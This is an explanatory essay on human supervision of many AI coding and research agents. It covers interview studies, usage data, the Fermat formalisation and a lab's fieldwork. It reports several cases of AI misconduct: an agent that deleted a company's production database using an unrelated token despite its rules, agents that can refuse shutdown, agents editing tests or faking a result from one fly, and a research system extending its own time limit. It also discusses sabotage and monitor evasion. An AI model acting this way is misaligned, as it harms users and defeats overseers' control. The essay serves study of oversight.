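Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't watch their agents because the tasks were small and quick, so they could wait a moment and check the result. Waiting works less well when an agent runs for hours, as newer models can, because a mistake in the first ten minutes may spoil everything after it.

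Developers talked most about checking the finished work. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Developers took longer to read an agent's code than their own, and when they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

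To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. They trusted the agent's plan and they trusted passing tests, two shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues also describe. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd, and they trusted the agent on unfamiliar work, such as code that used a library new to them. One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer if the agents agreed.

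None of these would have caught the price problem. Both agents followed their plans, their tests passed, and their summaries could have been accurate. A second agent given the same ticket would have had no more information about the stored copies.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, but a shop's prices deserve more careful checking. The study can't show how widespread the shortcuts are, because most participants came from one well-funded company and the researchers wanted to identify practices, not count them. The interviews were about supervising agents in general, and someone who runs several at once has even less time to check beyond each agent's summary.

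### Better supervision or habit?

Anthropic's usage data cover far more people but give less evidence of what they were thinking. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each action or carry on without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds.

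Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience. New users approve every step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that account, but they could look the same if people had become less careful. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt instead, so her interruptions will rise even if she catches fewer mistakes. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. The people with 750 sessions were also unusual and may have worked differently from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach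 that number by February.

The reasons people interrupt agents are also inconclusive, because Anthropic did not report how they change with experience. In its sample, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had all the help they needed, or wanted to do the next step themselves. The most informative figure would be the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch at each level of experience, but the usage data don't include it.

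Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

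The testers seemed to act out of habit, but the test may exaggerate the problem because they had no project of their own to lose. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone proves little because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, which uses software to check each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 commands that the software would have let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. A person who sees only the rare doubtful command might do better, though, than one who has just clicked "approve" fifty times. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so future figures on automatic approval will be weaker evidence of what users choose.

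When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a command and takes little effort to send back. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user had a better idea, but even then the user has evidently read the plan.

The evidence that people approve commands out of habit is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become better supervisors, at least when they approve commands one at a time. The rise in interruptions shows that many experienced users are still paying some attention, but it doesn't show that they catch more problems.

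### Tired supervisors

Supervising AI also seems to be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, report on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. "Oversight" in the survey meant how much direct monitoring the AI tools needed, for example when someone watches several agents, according to the CHRO Association, a group for personnel executives. Workers whose AI use required high oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. Self-reported productivity was higher with up to three AI tools but fell sharply among those who used four or more. Engineering and software development ranked fourth among job functions for this fatigue, behind functions including marketing and human resources.

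The survey relied on self-reports, and it can't establish that supervision caused the fatigue. People in demanding jobs may use more tools and be more tired anyway. A developer can also run a dozen agents in one tool, so the drop at four tools doesn't imply a limit of four agents.

The amount of code to read is a more direct reason for strain. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Reading one minute of an agent's output takes 3.5 to 10 minutes. The fan-out formula implies that a developer who read every line could not keep even two agents fully busy.

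### Faster, but no more in control

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with this and tested it in a controlled experiment. Its planning screen identifies which tickets would edit the same file and which need another ticket's result. The tool also logs and briefly summarizes each session, and its dashboard has a card for every task that turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs an answer. Sixteen developers at Microsoft each spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with ParallelPilot and up to 20 on another without it. The researchers varied the order and which project each developer did with the tool.

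Developers using ParallelPilot completed an average of 5.69 of the six tickets, compared with 4.19 without it, and completed 63% more tickets per minute. They also ran more agents at once, with an average peak of 3.25 instead of 2.31. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. A bigger limitation is that nobody had to review code or merge changes, which is when a developer would discover the price problem or let it through. The experiment shows that a good display helps people coordinate more work in a short session, but it doesn't show that they would supervise the work well.

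Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Developers may also stop regarding the code as theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 80.8% for those who worked without AI. Only 2 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group claimed sole authorship, compared with 13 of 26 in the other group. The ChatGPT group may just have been accurate, because ChatGPT had written part of their code. These students also used a single chatbot, so the result can't show whether professionals running several agents would feel the same way.

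For a professional, the practical problem is having to change code she doesn't understand. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a change as small as a font size took quite a while because an agent had written the surrounding code. Another, interviewed by Long and colleagues, kept track of a project by reading the agents' notes and said, "I'm not looking at code." That developer might willingly take responsibility for the program but be unable to explain what it does.

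### A control room for agents

Laurynas Adomaitis and Sverker Janson, of the Swedish research institute RISE, think people who supervise agents need something like a control room. In RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, Janson says he has seven agent terminals open. Adomaitis calls this a very poor interface because it doesn't show where the agents are in their work or how they relate to one another.

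In *A conversation about agentic AI, trust, margins of error, interfaces*, Adomaitis suggests learning from real-time strategy games, in which a player commands many units on a map while the action continues. He explains that these games give the player an overview without requiring them to control every unit all the time. The player zooms out to see where attention is needed and zooms in to act. Agents would also have positions on a screen, and the supervisor could group, stop and start them with simple commands.

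The comparison works well for finding an agent that has stopped, but less well for judging what an agent has done. A game records each unit's position and damage exactly, while a display of agents may depend on what the agents report. The map would have shown both agents in the price example as healthy and finished.

RISE also describes an experiment in which several agents spent two weeks building a large software product. When every step had to pass full validation, the agents got stuck in loops. They made progress only after the researchers let them submit imperfect code and fix it later. "If the code is 95 percent correct, commit it," Adomaitis advises. This is an anecdote without measurements, but it gives a plausible reason not to stop agents at every small step. The advice is safe only while mistakes stay inside the project and someone can find them afterwards.

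These studies support plans more strongly than any other feature of a control room. Developers put effort into plans, users often reject them, and a bad plan is easy to change before the work starts. Because people later treat the plan as a record of what happened, the display should also mark every point where the agent departed from it.

The developer also needs to see what each agent's work depends on. ParallelPilot can warn her that two tickets will edit the same file, but the two price changes might be in different files. A better system would tell both her and the agent writing the bulk update that stored prices now exist and that every price change must delete them. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that such a message would often be enough for the agent to adjust its code.

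When an agent reports a task as finished, the display should show the evidence next to the claim. For the price pages, that evidence would be the changed lines, the results of tests on the combined code, and a note of whether the agent wrote or altered those tests. Xia and colleagues had to correct their first results partly because agents had edited test files. None of these studies tested whether putting evidence beside each claim improves review, but it would make a developer who relies on test results less likely to rely on the wrong ones.

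Agents may not stop as soon as they are told to. In the agent teams that Osmani describes, an agent finishes its current step before it shuts down, and it can reject the lead agent's request to shut down if it gives a reason. The developer needs a stop command that works without an agent's agreement, and a way to undo what the agents did before they stopped. Version control makes undoing changes to code fairly easy because it keeps every earlier version, but it can't recall a sent email or restore a deleted customer record.

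Finally, the system should ask for approval only on decisions that matter, such as plans, merges and irreversible actions. Each request should explain the consequences in plain words, since a developer who doesn't recognise a dangerous command may not know to refuse it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A central tool for supervising agents is useful only if the agents' actions pass through it. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026 because of an action that never appeared in any code review.

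PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of the service that customers don't use. The agent was running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It came across credentials that did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a string that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete data. A single command took nine seconds to remove the live database and the backups stored with it.

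When customers arrived the next morning to collect their cars, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, but the firms' Saturday business had already been disrupted.

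Reviewing the agent's pull requests would not have helped, because the agent deleted the data directly instead of proposing a code change. Keeping the agent in its own copy of the code would not have helped either, because the token was on the same machine and gave access to the live service. An approval prompt might have helped, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer would have seen that the command would delete something but not that it was the customers' data.

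The agent deleted the volume even though its instructions included rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked why, it quoted one of these rules and replied that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane confirms that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's and his own. He calls the reply a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything after the event.

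Crane blames Cursor and Railway. In a statement to ABC News, Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than its job required.

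They also agree that nothing delayed the deletion. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. With that delay, Crane could have cancelled the agent's deletion before his customers noticed.

Giving agents more access than they need is more dangerous when there are several of them. In the teams that Osmani describes, every new agent starts with the lead agent's permission settings, so a developer who lets the lead skip permission checks also lets the others skip them. The marketplace developer could instead give each agent a token that covers only its ticket and expires when the work is done. The agent writing a clearer message for empty searches doesn't need to be able to change prices or delete the database that stores them.

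## Projects in which one person directs hundreds of agents

A developer with three coding agents can try to read what they write. In August 2026, dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days. A focused person can read 20 to 40 lines of ordinary code a minute, and at that rate reading them all would take three to six years of full-time work. Yet the researcher could show that the result was correct, even to people who had no reason to trust him. Other large teams of agents have produced an operating system and what may be a new enzyme system, but nobody can vouch for those with the same confidence.

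### Two proofs of one theorem

The 13 million lines prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to formalise it, which means writing out every step in a language a computer can check. They used Lean.

Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, directed the work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and none of the mathematics. While the agents worked, people occasionally encouraged them or commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions in its announcement, and one was to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents decided how to split up the proof, wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them.

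The most important human decision was to move the agents to a platform called Prove2Me before the successful run, because in early attempts they had lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed the platform, which links each statement to the smaller ones its proof depends on, so any agent can see what is ready to work on.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a later run with far more agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering. (A lemma, in the table below, is a result that helps to prove a bigger one.)

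| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| What people supplied | The theorem, in one line | The theorem, 59 intermediate statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas and a one-sentence sketch of the route |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database that the agents organised |
| Direction during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
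| Length of the proof | About 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |

People imposed only a hierarchy on the second team, with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The Russian technology site iXBT describes what the lead did in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Within ten minutes it had set up five database tables, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes the helpers had proved three statements and judged 47 too hard for the time available. The lead postponed those 47 and put nearly all the helpers on the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers started creating subtasks and picking them up without waiting for orders.

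The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks and proved it 28.4 hours into the run.

Deciding what to postpone is part of setting strategy, so the lead agent had taken over most of the conductor's jobs. People still set the goal and the limits. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing) that he had expected people to have to design how agents are organised, but now thinks AI can learn to do that too.

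The second run is weaker evidence for this than it seems. People gave less direction during the work but far more before it, since the 59 intermediate statements outlined the proof and the 47 lemmas came from the first proof. Mintzberg's conductors also did most of their managing before the concert. Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. In earlier trials, more than half of their 100-agent runs on a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and somebody had to stop or restart them.

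They also set limits in advance, because nobody could have followed a thousand agents live. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access, software checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed what the team had done.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

In Lean, a statement works like an exact specification, and a proof is code that has to meet it. A comparatively small program called the kernel accepts the proof if every step follows from the rules of logic and rejects it otherwise, regardless of who wrote it or how clumsily.

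People therefore have to trust the kernel, a few basic axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the agents. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents add intermediate statements without human approval, because these matter only if they help to prove a statement that people have already checked. Agents can't prove a false statement, and a true but useless one doesn't help the proof. A mistake in an intermediate statement therefore wastes time but can't get into the result, whereas nothing in the marketplace stopped the pricing agent's misreading from reaching the buyers.

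Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August, but the platform checks each piece of a proof separately and assumes that the pieces it depends on are correct. Within half an hour, an agent told the project's readers that the theorem was proved on Prove2Me, pending an independent recheck. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. It then ran two outside checking tools, one of them an independent version of the kernel. This was a sensible precaution because checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the same theorem pass as checked.

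Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had five years of funding to formalise a proof of the theorem himself. He recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that when Anthropic first emailed him, he assumed the sender was a crank. He later compiled the code and ran one of the checking tools, and the code passed. His low opinion of the sender might have been a good reason not to spend months reading an ordinary proof, but it didn't matter here because he could check the proof with software.

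### Proving the wrong thing

Lean's kernel checks that a proof fits a statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. If somebody formalising Fermat's theorem types "n is greater than 2 and less than 2" by mistake, no number qualifies, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their originals. A similar problem has arisen at Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents to open mathematical problems. It reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026, but some are valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

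The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to check because it fits on one line and Lean's main library, Mathlib, already had an agreed version for the team to compare with its own. For most other results, somebody has to read the statements carefully. Auguste Poiroux, whose team had used an agent to formalise a proof, wrote on a Lean community forum (2025) that people had checked the critical statements by hand.

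Prove2Me makes the person who proposes a project confirm each core statement with a separate click. Clicking can become a habit, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed, but the person also compares the original mathematics with a translation of the Lean code. An agent that has seen only the code writes this translation in ordinary mathematics. People who can't read Lean can make the comparison, although the translating agent may make mistakes.

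The marketplace seller could divide the work in the same way. Software can block any sale below cost, so she doesn't have to read the negotiations to check for one. But she has to decide whether "cost" includes postage and the marketplace's fee. If she forgets the fee, every sale can pass the check and still lose money.

Even a correct proof of the right statement can be hard to maintain and understand. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the first proof, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements repeat another one word for word. After one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. The files have no comments, because the team removed the agents' notes before release for mixing mathematics with bookkeeping. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody can claim to understand all of this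 proof. Buzzard still plans to produce a guide to the modern proof that people can explore. Peng can answer for the result and defend it, but no one yet understands it as well as owning an outcome would normally require.

### When tests do the checking

Most software is tested rather than proved correct. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, was ported to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days.

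A port is unusually easy to test because its output can be compared with the old program's. But tests, unlike a proof, cover only the inputs somebody tried. If the tests open files with names of up to 100 characters, they can't rule out a crash at 300. An engineer who hasn't read the new code can vouch for the behavior the tests cover, but has to be ready to fix bugs in the rest.

Tests are stronger evidence if the agents have never seen them. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes an experiment in which the coding-tool company Cursor had agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor judged the results with millions of database queries that had known answers. The agents did not know this test suite existed, so they could not edit it or write code just to pass it. Every configuration of Cursor's newer system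 passed the whole suite.

According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed the code for eight days without a break. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Because the system was built from scratch, there was no original to compare it with.

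Anyone with the laptop can confirm that it starts, but that doesn't show whether the login screen would keep an intruder out or whether a power cut would destroy their files. The agents' own tests cover only the problems the agents thought of. These gaps hardly matter for a prototype, but before other people stored anything on the system, somebody would have to decide what it must guarantee and have it tested independently. Anthropic presented both this project and the second Fermat run when it launched the model, so they were probably chosen because they succeeded.

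### Who found the enzyme?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. In early October, nobody knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Other biologists can study it, but no program can certify that a finding is new or important.

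Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not see them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

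If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by that route, and two groups may have found the same thing independently, as often happens in science. Mestre's other suggestion could still be right. If a biologist told the agents which kind of gene to look near, then picked one candidate from the hundreds they returned, those two choices might be most of the discovery, even though the agents did nearly all the work. If the agents made both choices, "Claude-led" is a fair description.

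Outsiders could judge how much a person guided the work from a record of the original instructions, every later message from a person, and who selected the result for publication. The record should also cover abandoned runs, because choosing which of five searches to continue is a way of guiding the work. Outsiders can't see that choice if a company describes only the search that succeeded.

The first Fermat run comes closer to this standard. Anthropic published a timeline, examples of Peng's instructions and an account of the failed attempts, though Claude chose most of the excerpts from its own reasoning. People other than Peng also contributed. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory at Columbia, says he built Prove2Me with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects led by people, and credited those projects.

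Assigning blame requires the same kind of record. After the seller's bad night, a log could show that the pricing agent misread a discount, that her brother had typed "be tougher" the afternoon before, and that she had never set a minimum price. Without a log, everyone involved would probably blame the AI.

### Agents that review other agents

People can't read even a small share of what a thousand agents produce, which is the main argument for having agents review one another and pass only the exceptions to a person. In the first Fermat run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last morning, a false lemma got past one reviewer, but another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

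Cursor tried giving reviewers different evidence. One saw the full transcript of an agent's work, another saw only the output, and a third saw only the codebase. None caught everything, but they were more reliable together.

However, Lean checked the Fermat proof, so the false lemma could not have entered it even if every reviewer had missed the error. Good reviewing saved time, but the correctness of the result did not depend on it. In an operating system or a biological discovery, a mistake that every reviewer misses remains in the result.

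Adding reviewers helps much less if they all miss the same mistakes. Suppose a team of agents makes 1,000 mistakes and each reviewer misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers will let about 10 through. But if the reviewers all run on the same model, and 50 of the mistakes are ones that no agent on that model recognises, two reviewers will let about 53 through and ten will still let through 50.

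There is some evidence that models share blind spots. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias could approve a weak report because it would have written the same one, or reject a person's correction. Epoch AI did not test teams of reviewers, so its result can't show how often this would happen in a team. In *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Understanding AI also warns that large groups of agents may be prone to groupthink. A supervisor can reduce the risk by using a different model for some of the reviews, or by asking for different methods. The agent that found the counterexample used the same model as the reviewer it corrected but a different method, since it did the calculation.

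A central coordinator limits errors too. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports that errors grew up to 17 times faster in teams that did not share information than with a single agent, but only about four times faster in teams with a coordinator. The person in charge then depends on what the coordinator passes on. In Cursor's system, a neutral agent settles conflicts between changes. The agents work too fast for a person to settle every conflict by hand, but two planning agents also unknowingly built the same feature in different ways, and a person would want to know about that. Cursor now has its agents record design decisions in shared documents.

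Agents' forecasts need the same treatment. If the lead agent in the second Fermat run had reported that Langlands–Tunnell had a less than 1% chance of success, a reasonable supervisor might have cancelled the work and lost the proof. In the first run, agents estimated that one step would take weeks, then finished it in just over two hours. Another step was estimated to take days, until an agent checking another agent's estimate noticed that it needed a theorem the project rated at months. A summary that gave only the agreed figure would have hidden how unsure the team was.

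If the reviewing agents also decide what counts as an exception, they decide what the supervisor sees. She can set some of the rules herself before the work starts, requiring the agents to refer to her any irreversible action, any change to the goal, and any costly matter on which reviewers disagree, along with both opinions. These rules would not reveal a mistake that every reviewer accepts, so she also has to check work that nobody flagged. The seller might read 20 randomly chosen conversations a week from those her reviewing agents had approved. If two of them mislead the buyer, she learns that her reviewers are missing a kind of error that would not appear in their exception reports.

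## A biology laboratory using agents, and what employers must provide

A supervisor who checks a random sample of agents' work still has to recognise a mistake, and the result alone may not reveal one. In a computational biology laboratory, an agent reported acceptable averages for a group of fruit flies, although it had calculated them from a single fly. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes this and other episodes from their fieldwork. They conclude that people can oversee agents only if the companies that build the agents and the organisations that use them make it possible.

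### Right numbers, wrong method

The biologists and computer scientists in the laboratory test how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do ordinary research jobs such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results. They turn each job into a repeatable task with criteria for success. The team runs the agents under set conditions without watching them continuously, then reviews the outputs and logs to judge whether scientists would accept the method.

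One task used video of flies moving while an LED switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory usually calculates averages for each fly and then averages those across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

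With another set of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. The team could make the test harder to pass by luck, for instance with some fast flies and some that barely move, so that no single fly is close to the average. But a scientist using the agent for new research has no correct answer to compare with, so they can only judge the method.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Ryo, the lead researcher, starts with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong. He also likes to separate stance from swing with a cutoff speed. A trained classifier might work just as well, but he can see a cutoff as a line on the graph.

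These checks take seconds and catch gross errors, but they can miss a subtle one. The labels only make sense while the fly is walking, so the agent has to line up the leg data with a second file that records when the fly walks. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can land one frame away from the movement it describes. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot looks plausible. A reviewer would probably look for this mistake only if she already knew about it.

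### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". A language model turns the goal into a plan, and software carries out the plan with whatever tools it has. Meaning can get lost at either step. With the flies, the goal was sound and the output looked fine, but the agent left out a step needed to make the comparison scientifically meaningful. The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, is another example. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

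Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four parts. The first is knowing what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, such as the problem with Python and MATLAB. The second is observing the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output, and being able to interpret them. The third is controlling how the agent works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions. The fourth is intervening in time to pause, correct or reverse the agent's work before a small error grows.

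Intervention depends on the other three, because someone who doesn't know anything is wrong has no reason to press a pause button. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, companies emphasised intervention and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done.

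Recording everything is not enough either, because agents can produce a long record even when answering a simple question. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

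The laboratory is a favourable setting for oversight, because finding the agents' failures is the team's job. If a shortcut nearly gets past this team, a busy supervisor will probably miss it. The fieldwork can't show how often such failures happen, because Passi and Singh describe selected episodes rather than counting failures. Passi also co-wrote the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

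### How naming an owner can go wrong

In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is often the one nearest to the accident, even if she had little power to prevent it. Passi and Singh take the term from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish on people who work with robots and automated systems.

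An employer can create a moral crumple zone while trying to be responsible. Suppose the company that runs the seller's marketplace uses 40 agents and gives each one an "owner". Priya owns the agent that writes advertisements. One night it advertises hundreds of items below cost because another agent sent it the wrong prices. Priya couldn't see the other agent's logs. The IT department had set her agent's permissions, and the supplier had updated her agent's model two days earlier without telling her. She had 15 minutes a week to check the agent and needed a manager's approval to stop it. The company's incident form has a field for the owner of the agent that placed the advertisements, so her name goes on it.

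Priya had almost none of the four parts. She didn't know that the model had changed, couldn't see where the error came from, couldn't limit what her agent accepted from others, and couldn't intervene in time. Many agents make this kind of injustice more likely, because the harm often appears at the end of a chain and the cause may lie near the beginning.

Naming owners is still useful, because otherwise nobody knows whom to call at night. The company should record beside each owner's name what she can do. For Priya's agent, the entry might show that she can stop it without asking anyone, that IT is responsible for its permissions, and that a product manager is responsible for what happens when the pricing and advertising agents work together. If nobody is responsible for the connection between the two agents, the company will notice the gap when it fills in the form instead of after an accident.

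### Dividing the work between builders and employers

Passi and Singh divide responsibility between builders, who make the agents, and deployers, who decide where and how to use them. Builders should explain what each setting does and let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Builders should also choose what to show based on the task and the user. An expert doing risky work may need the detailed log, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries.

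Before they buy an agent, deployers should make the purchase conditional on access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after an accident. They should also define in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would include a wrong method, even if it did no visible damage. Under that rule, the laboratory would report the single-fly analysis even though its numbers were acceptable.

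The employer's most demanding duty is to give reviewers the means to do the job. Passi and Singh want organisations to recognise review as part of the work instead of adding it informally to a full workload. If a proper check takes two hours and the agents produce ten analyses a week, the employer has to find 20 hours of a qualified person's time each week. If it can find only ten hours, it should run fewer analyses, and so fewer agents, or decide openly which analyses will go unchecked.

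Reviewers also need authority. The organisation should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, order a rerun, or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. Reviewers need training in the subject as well as the software, because a general course on AI would not teach them to average each fly separately. One good exercise would be to have them look for known errors in old analyses, including a shift of one frame.

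People can't always resolve the doubts they raise. For example, a researcher may suspect that an agent chose an unsuitable classifier but not know enough statistics to be sure. She needs a named person to ask, a deadline for the answer, and a rule that the agent stays stopped until the answer arrives. Without that rule, the agent could carry on while she waits.

Finally, few people will use their authority to stop work if doing so damages their careers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding careful oversight, and keeping the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. In a laboratory, a colleague from another project could check an analysis that its main researcher hopes to publish. A seller who works alone can't separate these roles, which is one reason to build firm limits into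 the software.

An employer could go further and promise not to penalize anyone for stopping an agent in good faith, even if the agent turns out to have been working correctly. Suppose researchers stop agents ten times in a year, and nine of the stops prove unnecessary and waste an hour each. If the tenth saves three weeks of work, the stops have saved far more time than they wasted. A manager who judges each stop separately will see nine wasted hours, and may discourage people from making the tenth stop.

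### Keeping the skill to judge the work

Training helps less if the job weakens the skills people learn. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve an agent's work get fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and do the task themselves. Beginners may never acquire the skill. This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation to work that is largely judgement.

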